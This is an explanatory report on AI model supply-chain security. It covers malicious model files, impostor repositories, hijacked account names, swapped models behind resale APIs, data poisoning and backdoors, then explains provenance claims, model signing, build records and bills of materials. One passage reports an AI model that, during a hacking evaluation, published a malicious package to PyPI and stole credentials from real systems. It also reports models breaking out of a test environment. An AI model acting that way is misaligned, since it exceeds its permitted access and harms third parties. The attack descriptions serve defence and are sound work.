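# Certifying Where AI Models Come From: Supply-Chain Security Standards and What a Certificate Can Prove

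## The AI supply chain and the ways it is attacked

An AI system is software built around a trained model, and very few organisations make every part of one themselves. Most take a model from one supplier, data from another and programs from hundreds of volunteers, then run the result on rented machines. The AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services behind a system. This list comes from guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026. The US National Security Agency and six other agencies, from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, co-signed it.

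Attackers target supply chains because one corrupted part reaches everyone who uses it. Makers of ordinary software have faced this problem for decades and have developed decent methods of checking what they install. AI adds two parts that those methods cover poorly, the model and its training data, and these cause most of the difficulty in certifying where a model came from.

### What one company takes on trust

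Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort incoming claims letters. Training a large model from scratch takes more money and computing power than the insurer has. So it downloads an open model, meaning one whose developer gives the weights away, from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models and datasets.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it does. A large model has billions of them, stored in files of many gigabytes, and a program sets their values automatically during training. The program gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, adjusts the weights slightly to improve that prediction, and repeats this millions of times.

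The insurer assumes that the account on the download page belongs to the developer it names, that nobody changed the file after training, and that nobody planted anything harmful in the training text. Often it also trusts a volunteer it has never met, because the most convenient copy for a small company is a compressed one that the volunteer made from the original. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that this kind of compression produces a different file with the same name, which can behave a little differently.

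The next stage is fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights on a much smaller dataset. The insurer buys 40,000 old claims letters from a data broker, each with a label such as "pay" or "investigate". It now also relies on the broker, whoever wrote the labels, and anyone who had access to the file in between.

To run the model, the insurer installs a free program that loads the weights and passes letters in and answers out. That program installs the packages it depends on, and those install theirs. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects, enough to take an AI system from raw data to daily use, and found that they pull in 11,508 packages, with roughly 392 million lines of code in all. One insurer would use only some of the 48 projects, but it still won't read all the code they bring in.

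The system runs on graphics processors that the insurer rents from a cloud company, so the chips, their drivers and the data centre's staff are also part of the supply chain. For the hardest letters, the insurer pays an outside service to query a larger model. The insurer sees the answers and the invoice, and has to trust that the invoice correctly names the model that produced the answers.

The insurer can guard against some of these attacks with two old and reliable tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing even one of the billions of numbers in a model's weights changes the hash. If the developer publishes the hash of the weights, the insurer can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two. To sign the file, the developer uses a secret key to make a cryptographic mark for it. Anyone with the matching public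 key can then check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that file.

Both tools work as well on a model as on a spreadsheet, but they only protect the file from publication onwards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such checks do not cover anything somebody did to the data before publishing it.

### Five kinds of attack

The crudest attack hides ordinary malicious code in the model file. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five were in GGUF, a common format for running language models on a personal computer.

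The main account responsible, Mir2k, uploaded two models and added a Windows trojan (a program that lets an outsider control the machine) to the end of each file, after the weights. Programs that load GGUF files read only the parts that the file's header points to, so they skipped the trojan and the model ran normally. Days later, the uploader changed the chat template, a small script inside the file that wraps each message before the model reads it. The new template made the model begin every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would extract the trojan from the file and start it.

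Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). One of the five files was still available on Ollama, another download site. KIberblick could identify it there without opening it, because its hash matched the one in Düzgün's analysis. Before anyone knew the file was malicious, a buyer who compared hashes would have found no mismatch, because the file was exactly what its uploader meant to publish.

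Better file formats can prevent some of these attacks. The loader for Safetensors, a rival format, rejects any file with extra bytes after the weights, but a Safetensors model can still come with a poisoned chat template.

Attackers can also get malicious code onto the same machines by compromising a software dependency. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites a 2024 case in which attackers corrupted a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed a cryptocurrency miner. In early 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI models.

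Later that year an AI model carried out an attack of this kind by itself, as described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had given its model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a fictional company and told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant that it did. The model found instructions for the company's staff to install a package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes.

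PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. One was a security company's malware scanner. The model stole credentials from it and used them to get further into the company's systems. In a fuller review that September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic called the behaviour reckless and found that the model had discounted considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. The sites that distribute models are exposed in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems.

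Substitution means the buyer asks for one model and gets another, or none at all. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository whose page copied that of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word and included instructions to run a script that stole passwords. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The attackers had almost certainly inflated the download count, so it is a poor estimate of the number of victims, and popularity is an unreliable sign of quality.

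Starting in September 2026, attackers uploaded 31 repositories to Hugging Face in two waves, disguised as small versions of the open model Qwen2. Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the most popular one had 28,412 downloads and contained only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed the script because they looked for known malware and dangerous file types, and it was neither.

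A correct name also gives little protection. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when a developer abandons an account on Hugging Face, someone else can register its name and put a different model at the old address. Any system that fetches the model by name alone then downloads the replacement.

Substitution is harder to spot when the model runs on someone else's computer. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers and tested 24 model offerings from three of the most popular in depth. They sent each offering prompts whose answers tend to differ from model to model, and 11 of the 24 failed this identity check. The check is probabilistic, so a failure is good evidence of a swap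 but not proof. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Whatever the cause, a doctor relying on the resellers would have received much less accurate answers under the same model name.

A provider that seems honest could also swap models for mundane reasons. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a busy provider that reroutes requests to a less loaded variant of the model. The customer sees only the returned text, and a provider that wanted to hide the swap could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

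Data poisoning means putting harmful examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A poisoner may want to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Someone at the insurer's data broker could add a few hundred letters that all contain an odd phrase and are labelled "pay". The fine-tuned model would sort other letters correctly but approve any claim containing the phrase. For models that learn from the open web, the poisoner doesn't need an accomplice. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) notes that a poisoner can simply put the material on web pages that a developer's software will later collect. In a 2025 experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

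It is unclear how often people poison training data outside the laboratory. The eight agencies state that adversaries are already doing so, but they name no case. In the best-documented episode of bad training data, which was probably not sabotage, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The finding came in December 2023. Cesarano and Monperrus add that nobody could list all the other image generators derived from the dataset. If a famous public dataset could contain that much criminal material, a private one could contain a few hundred doctored sentences, and most buyers of the finished model would have no way to learn that they were affected.

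The last kind of attack changes the model's weights, either by fine-tuning on poisoned data or by editing them directly while the file is stored or transferred between organisations. Here too, the well-documented cases involve people who do it openly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that somebody has removed the model's safety guardrails. Uploaders advertise the change because users want it.

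A secret change needs no rarer skill, just a less candid label. There is no good count of secret changes, and it's hard to see how anyone would make one, since a careful job leaves no virus for a scanner to find. (Both of Mir2k's models were of the uncensored sort. The people who downloaded them had knowingly accepted one alteration by a stranger and received a trojan as well.)

### Why nobody can read the weights

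A buyer who distrusts a piece of ordinary software can, as a last resort, read its source code. If a claims program pays out whenever a letter contains a certain phrase, a patient programmer can find the line of code responsible. A model that does the same has no such line, because what it has learned is spread across billions of numbers, each of which plays a small part in many behaviours. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish between things that people or machines write as explicit logic, such as programs and configuration files, and things produced by training. Nobody can work out a trained model's behaviour just by inspecting its contents, though researchers are developing ways to search for backdoors.

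The buyer also cannot check a model by repeating the training and comparing the results. For some ordinary software, an outsider can rebuild the program from its source code and get an identical file with an identical hash, so a mismatch exposes tampering. The eight agencies recommend this for models as well. It should work for tasks such as converting a model from one format to another, but it fails for training, which matters most. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that tiny differences in the timing and rounding of calculations build up over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights even without tampering.

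That leaves testing, which the agencies also recommend. Testing catches a model that performs badly in general, but it is much weaker against a backdoor, because whoever planted the trigger will have picked an input the insurer is unlikely to try.

The insurer needs to know three things about anything it takes from outside: who made it, whether it has been changed, and what it will do. A signature helps establish who made it, provided the insurer knows whose key it is and has some reason to trust that person, since Mir2k could have signed those files too. A hash shows whether the file has changed since someone computed the hash. Neither shows what the model will do. For that, the insurer can run its own tests and ask which data and earlier models the model came from and who has handled it. It mostly has to take the supplier's word for the answers.

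## What a claim of model provenance says

Suppose the insurer asks its supplier about the claims-sorting model, and the supplier answers, "We know where this model comes from." That sentence can carry up to five separate claims:

- A particular person or organisation published the model.
- Nobody has changed the file since then.
- The model derives from certain earlier models, and from no others.
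- Its developers trained it on certain data.
- They used a certain process, and certain people controlled it.

Provenance is the history of a model, and it covers all five claims. Security engineers use "authenticity" for the claim about the publisher and "integrity" for the claim about changes. "Lineage" refers to the claim about earlier models and datasets. Any of the five can be true while the others are false, and different people are in a position to know whether each one is true.

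### Who could know

The claim about the publisher is false when an impostor uploads the model. Protect AI, a company that scans models for security problems, describes in *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* how people register Hugging Face accounts under the names of well-known organisations, or very similar names, to pass off compromised models as genuine. The impersonated organisation knows at once that it didn't publish the model, but Hugging Face often knows only which account uploaded the file, not who is behind the account.

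Any edit to the file makes the integrity claim false. An outsider can check this claim more easily than the other four, by comparing hashes.

A lineage claim is false if the developer names the wrong parent model or leaves one out. The developer normally knows the immediate parent, but for earlier ancestors it relies on what the parent's developer chose to disclose. Outsiders can sometimes detect an undeclared parent by statistically comparing the two models' weights.

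Even a model's developer knows only which files it used for training, because nobody has read all the web text in them. Buyers usually know much less, and less than they used to. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that the share going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

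Smaller projects do no better at identifying their training data. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined about 152,000 models with at least one "like" on the site, plus their ancestors, and could link only 39,942 of them to an identifiable training dataset.

The claim about process is false if the developer skipped a step it says it took, added one it doesn't mention, or let in someone who changed the result. People with access to the training machines and their logs can know whether this happened, but an outsider has to get the logs from the company under review. In a South Korean government competition to build national AI models, ten outside experts reviewed the entrants' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). A government can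 make such access a condition of entry, but an insurer buying one model usually can't require it.

### How little lineage anyone records

A developer who uploads a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face can name the base model in an optional field. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, checked all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable information about the base model in only 25.8%, though by their count 99.6% of the models are fine-tuned from another model. Popular models are better documented, but 54.3% of the top fifth by downloads still lacked this information. Entries can also be wrong, because uploaders copy them from other repositories.

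Knowing a model's parent doesn't tell a buyer how its makers changed that parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that 167,089 language models, 52.7% of those studied, lacked an explicit statement of how their makers had reused the earlier model. A buyer reading such a model's page can't tell whether the makers only compressed the parent or trained it on new data, and the two can go wrong in very different ways.

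These gaps matter most after someone finds a fault in a model and needs to know where it has spread. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar tried to trace that spread for 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names, followed the base-model field to find derivatives, and looked for the names in applications hosted on Hugging Face.

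They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 21,313 places across 5,040 code repositories. Repositories that mentioned the models had produced 185 software packages, and 1,239 hosted applications referred to them. People had fine-tuned 136 of the models into 419 derivatives.

One small model for judging the mood of a text had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories, 82 applications and 24 derivatives. Protect AI had flagged it because it is stored in pickle, an older file format that can run arbitrary code when loaded. Only four of the 24 derivatives had moved to the safer Safetensors format.

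The code figures measure exposure, because a program can name a model without ever running it. The most-mentioned model was one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. The figure of 419 derivatives is probably much too low, because Nguyen and colleagues could only find those whose uploaders had named the base model. If people who upload derivatives of these models name the base model as rarely as other uploaders do, the true number is nearer 1,600, though the records are so poor that this is only a rough guess.

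The study also looked at how programmers load these models. It converted 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories into graphs of how information moves through each program, then searched the graphs for the most common patterns around the model's name. None of the patterns included a check of a hash or a signature. The search could have missed a few careful programmers because it looked only for common patterns, but evidently most people do not make even the easy check.

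### Good records of a bad model

A model can have complete and accurate provenance records and still do harm. A laboratory could sign its files, name every parent model, publish all its data and let outsiders watch the training. If somebody had planted a few hundred poisoned web pages in the data, the records would correctly list those pages and all five claims would be true, but the model would contain a backdoor. Something similar happened with LAION-5B. The public knew that Stable Diffusion had been trained on data from it before anyone found the abuse images.

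Good records still helped there, because they showed that Stable Diffusion was affected. Provenance is much more useful for tracing a fault that someone has already found than for finding one.

Well-known publishers appear in Protect AI's database too. Besides Hugging Face's test model, it lists YOLO11, an image-recognition model on the account of its developer, Ultralytics, with 100 direct derivatives. Nobody is in doubt about who published either one. (A flag of this kind may reflect a risky file format and no bad intent.)

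Most models of unknown origin are probably harmless. Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, and nine months later its database of unsafe models had fewer than 17,000 entries. The scanner cannot detect poisoned data, so the other models could still be unsafe. But the origin field is surely blank in most cases because a hobbyist didn't bother to fill it in, and an anonymous volunteer's compressed copy may well be faithful to the original.

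Whether the insurer may legally use a model is also a separate matter. Many models are labelled with a permissive licence, which allows almost any use if the licence text and copyright notice accompany the work. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models with such labels and found that 95.8% lacked the licence text. The insurer could know exactly who made one of those models and still be unsure of its right to use it.

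Quality is a question for tests. A model with an impeccable history can be bad at sorting letters.

### Merges and imitations

The five claims are easy to apply to a model with one parent, one dataset and one developer. Many models have more complicated origins, usually without anyone trying to hide anything. In *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility*, Stemler and Fordyce of Cisco attribute this to routine practices: one team fine-tunes a model, another trains a smaller one to imitate it, and a third combines the result with other parts and releases it under a new name.

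A merge combines the weights of several models into one file, often by averaging them. The result has several parents, each with its own history, so its lineage branches. A merge might take 90% of its weights from one model and 10% from another, and there is no obvious share below which a parent stops mattering. The sensible rule is to treat a lineage claim about a merge as false if it leaves out any parent.

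An outsider would struggle to reconstruct the list from the file. Lan and colleagues took four blocks of weights at random from a single Qwen model, looked for the best match for each, and found the matches in four different models. Someone relying on that kind of comparison could mistake an ordinary fine-tuned model for a merge.

Distillation is training a model on another model's outputs to pass on the older model's abilities. The new model can pick up the older one's faults too, so a definition of lineage should include the older model even though the new one inherits none of its weights.

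*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) addresses this through its definition of open data, which requires a developer to publish any machine-generated data and explain how it was generated, including which older model was used. This works for deliberate distillation, where the developer knows which model it used, but less well for web text, a growing share of which comes from unidentified language models. A developer that trains on recent web pages can't list every model whose output is in its training data, and shouldn't claim to.

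### An account name that changes hands

Unit 42's research on abandoned accounts, published in September 2025, describes a hard case for the claim about the publisher. If a developer deletes its Hugging Face account, programs that request its models get an error, which their users may notice. If the developer first transfers its models to another account, for example after being acquired, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and the programs keep working. If the developer then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and users receive the stranger's model without an error.

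The researchers tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services whose catalogues offer models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered some of those account names and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own computers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running them. Google marked such models as verified in its catalogue, but this meant only that they could run on Vertex AI.

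After researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors have disappeared. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models whose names anyone could claim.

This attack works because users assume that an account still has the same owner as last year. The name on the page is correct, and the file is exactly what the current owner uploaded. A claim about the publisher therefore needs a date, and preferably something that does not transfer with the name, such as a signing key. Unit 42 recommends that programs request a specific commit, meaning one exact version of a repository, which a new owner with different files could not supply.

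### Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, a US company that makes a popular coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat credits the discovery to an outside developer, who routed the tool's traffic through his own program and read the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees instead.

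If VentureBeat is right that Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, Cursor revealed the connection by accident. The company confirmed it within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention it a mistake.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Cursor chose it after testing candidates for coding knowledge and for how well they ran in use. It then trained the model further on a large body of text, mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and a program adjusts its weights according to how good the solutions are. Cursor can describe the data it added, but it depends on Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.5, for information about what went into that model.

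Several companies also controlled parts of the process. According to a statement from Moonshot, reproduced in Willison (2026), Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's reinforcement-learning and hosting platform under an authorised commercial partnership.

Cursor's silence about its base model was misleading, but it is hard to call an omission false. A lineage claim therefore needs the words "and from no others". Without them, a supplier can leave out a parent model it would rather not disclose and still say nothing untrue.

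A customer can infer little about the model's other properties from the omission. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, against 44.2 for its predecessor. The partnership suggests that the use was lawful, although VentureBeat questioned whether Cursor had at first met the licence's requirement to credit Kimi. Customers who only wanted good code lost nothing, but those with a rule against Chinese models could have broken it without knowing.

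### Which country a model comes from

Composer 2 does not clearly belong to one country. A Cursor executive estimated that about a quarter of the computing used to make it went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. By that measure the model is mostly American, but its weights descend from a Chinese model. Longpre and colleagues faced the same problem when they counted downloads by country. They could credit an adapted model to whoever adapted it or to the developer of the base, and they consider both choices valid.

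South Korea's competition led to a dispute over this in January 2026. Naver Cloud, one of five entrants, had used a vision encoder from Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder converts images into numbers that the rest of the model can process. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports an analysis that found Naver's encoder and Qwen's to be 99.51% similar. Naver passed the performance tests, but the science ministry disqualified it. The ministry held that the developer of an independent model must train every part of it from scratch, starting with newly initialised weights.

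Critics accepted the facts about Naver's model but thought this was the wrong test of whether it was "Korean". Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that what matters is having the right and the ability to modify and run the model independently. By that standard, using a borrowed encoder with a suitable licence would not disqualify a model.

Other buyers define origin differently. The research project behind *Marginal utility, matrix factorization, and the Key-Value (KV) cache* (2026) admits only models of European or Canadian origin, "including by lineage", and checks where each component's weights came from, but it accepts foreign software libraries and published designs. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that a US procurement draft required AI "developed and produced" in the United States without explaining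 when a system qualifies.

An American version of either the Korean or the European rule would exclude Composer 2, while a rule based only on the final developer's location would admit it. A label that names a single country doesn't show which rule the supplier used. A buyer with a policy on countries therefore needs to know who trained the base model, supplied the data, did the fine-tuning and runs the model, and where each of them is, so that it can apply its own rule.

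## Signatures, build records and bills of materials

A supplier can back up its claims about a model with three kinds of record. A signature shows that the holder of a key approved certain files. A build record is a signed account of how somebody made those files and what they used. A bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software that went into them. None of these supports all five provenance claims.

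| Claim | Signature | Build record | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who published the model | Yes, if the buyer knows whose key it is | Only who ran the build | Names a supplier, often without proof |
| Nobody has changed it since | Yes, from the moment of signing | Yes, for the files whose hashes it contains | Only if it contains hashes and somebody signed it |
| Which earlier models it derives from | No | Yes, if the list of inputs is complete | As a statement by whoever wrote it |
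| Which data its developers used | No | Identifies the files, not what is in them | As a statement by whoever wrote it |
| What process they used, and who controlled it | No | As far as the recorder could see | At most a description |

Anyone can forge a build record or a bill of materials that nobody has signed, so signing comes first.

### Signing a model, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a signing method designed for models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. A model usually arrives as a folder that contains weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. If the developer signed each file separately, somebody could combine validly signed files from two different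 versions. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore recommends a single signature over the whole collection, which OMS produces as follows:

1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the folder. It can split very large files and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's secret key and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
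4. A certificate binds the key to an identity. A company can use a long-lived certificate from an authority that buyers already trust. Or it can use Sigstore, a free signing service. The developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a fresh key to that account for just long enough to sign one model.
5. Sigstore enters the signature and the certificate in a public log.
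6. The buyer downloads the model and the signature and tells the tool whose signature to expect. The tool checks the signature, hashes the buyer's copy of each file, and compares the results with the manifest.

The log is meant to protect against insiders. If a rogue employee releases a model as if the company had signed it, the log makes the signature visible to everyone, which helps if somebody at the company is watching. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes this, less exactly, as stopping the release.

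Suppose the insurer's model consists of three files, and an intruder at the download site changes one word of the chat template. The hashes here are invented and shortened (a real one has 64 characters).

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the insurer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3fa1… | 3fa1… |
| Tokenizer | b70c… | b70c… |
| Chat template | 5e92… | d804… |

The template's hashes differ, so verification fails for the whole model, even though the weights are intact. The intruder could put the hash d804 in the manifest instead, but the developer's signature would no longer match it. To sign the new manifest as the developer, the intruder would need the developer's key.

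The intruder can still sign the model with a different key. That signature is valid, and the insurer catches it only because it set the tool to require the developer's signature. A buyer who checks only whether the model is signed would accept the intruder's signature.

An ordinary download check, which compares a file's hash with a published one, gives less protection than a signature check. If the file and its published hash come from the same server, someone who controls the server can replace both. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares the hashes of the files it downloads, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as separate.

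### Who signs

NVIDIA was the first large distributor to adopt OMS. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. Buyers check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so it shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not what happened to the model before NVIDIA had it.

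IBM and the AI company Cohere adopted OMS around the end of 2025, according to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026). It is less clear whether Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, has fully adopted it. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says OMS is integrated there but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. A year later, in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind OMS, said they had been working with Kaggle to add signatures.

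The Kaggle design is convenient because an author uploads a model as usual and the site signs it in the background under the author's Kaggle identity, which leaves no long-term key for the author to lose. But the buyer has to trust the account instead of the key, and an account can pass to someone else. If a hub identified signers by username, a stranger who registered an abandoned name, as Unit 42's researchers did on Hugging Face, could presumably get valid signatures under it. A hub could prevent this by never reissuing names, or by identifying signers by a permanent account number.

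Nobody seems to have counted how many public models have an OMS signature. The nearest figure is from before OMS. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) looked at an older kind of signature on Hugging Face, which covers one change to a repository rather than the whole model. Developers had signed about 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes in 2023, and only 296 of those signatures were valid, or roughly one for every 6,800 changes.

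Results from the other sites in that study suggest that compulsory signing would raise the number and that better tools would prevent faulty signatures. Maven Central, the main source of Java packages, requires signing, and developers signed 97.1% of files there in 2023, but more than a quarter of the signatures failed verification. Signing is optional on Docker Hub, which distributes packaged applications, and its signing tool prevents faulty signatures. Developers used the tool on only 1% of releases, but every signature was valid.

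Schorlemmer and colleagues found that famous attacks had no discernible effect on signing at any of the sites. That included the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, one of the largest supply-chain attacks ever. If Hugging Face wanted signed models, warning people about trojans wouldn't be enough. It would probably have to require signatures and build the signing tool into the upload process.

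Somebody also has to check the signatures. Nguyen and colleagues found no such check in the common ways programmers load models. Maruseac proposes that PyTorch and other widely used AI libraries verify a model before loading it and stop if verification fails, so that programmers don't have to do the check themselves. As of July 2026 this was still a plan.

### Why training is hard to record

A lot can go wrong before anyone signs a model. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Training then resumed from the corrupted copy. If the company had signed the finished model, the signature would still have been valid.

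The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model at the end of training as well as at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. The earlier signature shortens the period in which a change could go undetected, but it doesn't cover the training itself, for which a buyer needs a build record.

Software developers have a set of requirements for such records called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which OpenSSF maintains. Its levels for builds depend mostly on how hard the record is to forge:

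- At level 0 there is no record.
- At level 1 there is one, but the developer may have written it by hand and left it unsigned.
- At level 2 a hosted build service makes the software and signs the record.
- At level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the developer's code.

The build record is usually an in-toto attestation. In-toto is an open format for signed statements about software, and OMS also uses it for manifests. Each attestation identifies one or more files by their hashes and makes a claim about them. In a build record, the claim covers the service that ran the build, the instructions it received, the source code and packages it used, and the build's start and finish times.

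Build records are manageable for ordinary software because a build often takes minutes and starts on a clean machine from one exact version of the source code. An outsider can sometimes repeat the build to check the record.

Training a large model can take months on thousands of processors. Few outsiders could afford to repeat it, and even a repeat wouldn't produce exactly the same weights. During training, the run crashes and restarts from checkpoints, and engineers adjust the settings or change the mix of data. A record that lists only the starting instructions would omit these restarts and changes.

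A model also has an enormous number of inputs, and listing them may not be enough. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* warns that an attacker can poison a model by changing the order in which it processes the training data. Such an attack would leave the list of files unchanged.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is best known for credentials that record where a photograph or video came from. Its guidance applies the same signed format to models and datasets. The credential of a fine-tuned model lists two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, and can include a hash of each. A developer can also issue a credential for every checkpoint that lists the previous checkpoint as an ingredient, so that later models can be traced to the point where they branched off.

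The guidance presents these credentials as a defence against data poisoning. They help against someone who alters a dataset after its owner has signed it, but not against harmful pages that were already on the web when the developer collected them.

Models also go through many more steps than most software, and each developer along the way may add test results. OMS currently allows one claim per signature file, so Maruseac expects a model with a long history to come with a few weight files and tens of attestation files.

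The group plans to combine them in a single file in version 2. Its first proposal puts one attestation on each line, but Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line. The remaining signatures would still be valid, and the buyer might never learn that the missing line recorded a failed test.

The SLSA levels don't yet have a settled meaning for model training. Members of the Coalition for Secure AI started adapting them in late 2025, and an OpenSSF group is studying how far back along a chain of models a buyer needs to check.

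### What goes into a bill of materials

A bill of materials is like the ingredients list on a food packet. Software companies already exchange these lists in two formats: CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both have added fields for AI.

CycloneDX treats a model as a component with a name, version, supplier, licence and hashes, and the author can attach a model card, a structured description of the model. The card has fields for the task, architecture, training datasets, performance measurements, intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations. A separate field lists the components the model was derived from.

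SPDX 3.0 records much the same information about models, plus training settings, energy use and a safety risk assessment. It describes datasets separately, with fields for how the data was collected, its known biases, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. SPDX is an ISO standard, but the edition ISO published in 2021 predates the AI fields, so its ISO status is no reason to trust those fields.

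A buyer can check only a few of these entries. It can compare a hash with the file, look up whether a listed package has known flaws, and repeat a performance test if it has the test questions. It generally can't confirm the list of training datasets or the statement that they contain no personal information. It also can't tell from an empty field for ancestors whether the model has none or the author didn't fill it in.

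The developer usually writes the bill of materials, and may be careless or have something to hide. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) criticises a format proposed by the company Manifest Cyber because it has no hashes or signatures and relies on the developer's honesty.

Automating bills of materials doesn't necessarily make them better. The tool ALOHA generates one for a Hugging Face model from the information its uploader provided. This saves typing, but the result can't be better than that information, which for most of the site's models doesn't even identify the base model.

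### A platform that keeps its own records

An author who watched the training and had no stake in the result would be more trustworthy. Vandendriessche and colleagues at Ghent University built a prototype platform, also called AIBoMGen, based on this idea.

The developer submits a model, a dataset and settings, and the platform trains the model in an isolated environment on its own machines. The platform then hashes all the inputs and outputs, puts the hashes in an in-toto attestation, writes a bill of materials in CycloneDX format, and signs both. Anyone with the platform's public key can verify the signatures. The developer can't edit the record, and can't run any code on the machines because that code could falsify the record.

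Making the records took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. But these were small jobs on one consumer graphics card, and hashing takes longer as files grow, so we can't infer much from this figure about training a large language model.

Vandendriessche and colleagues also report that the platform reliably detects changes to its files. They give no detection rates and evaluate security mostly by reasoning through possible attacks. Hashes should still catch any later change to a file.

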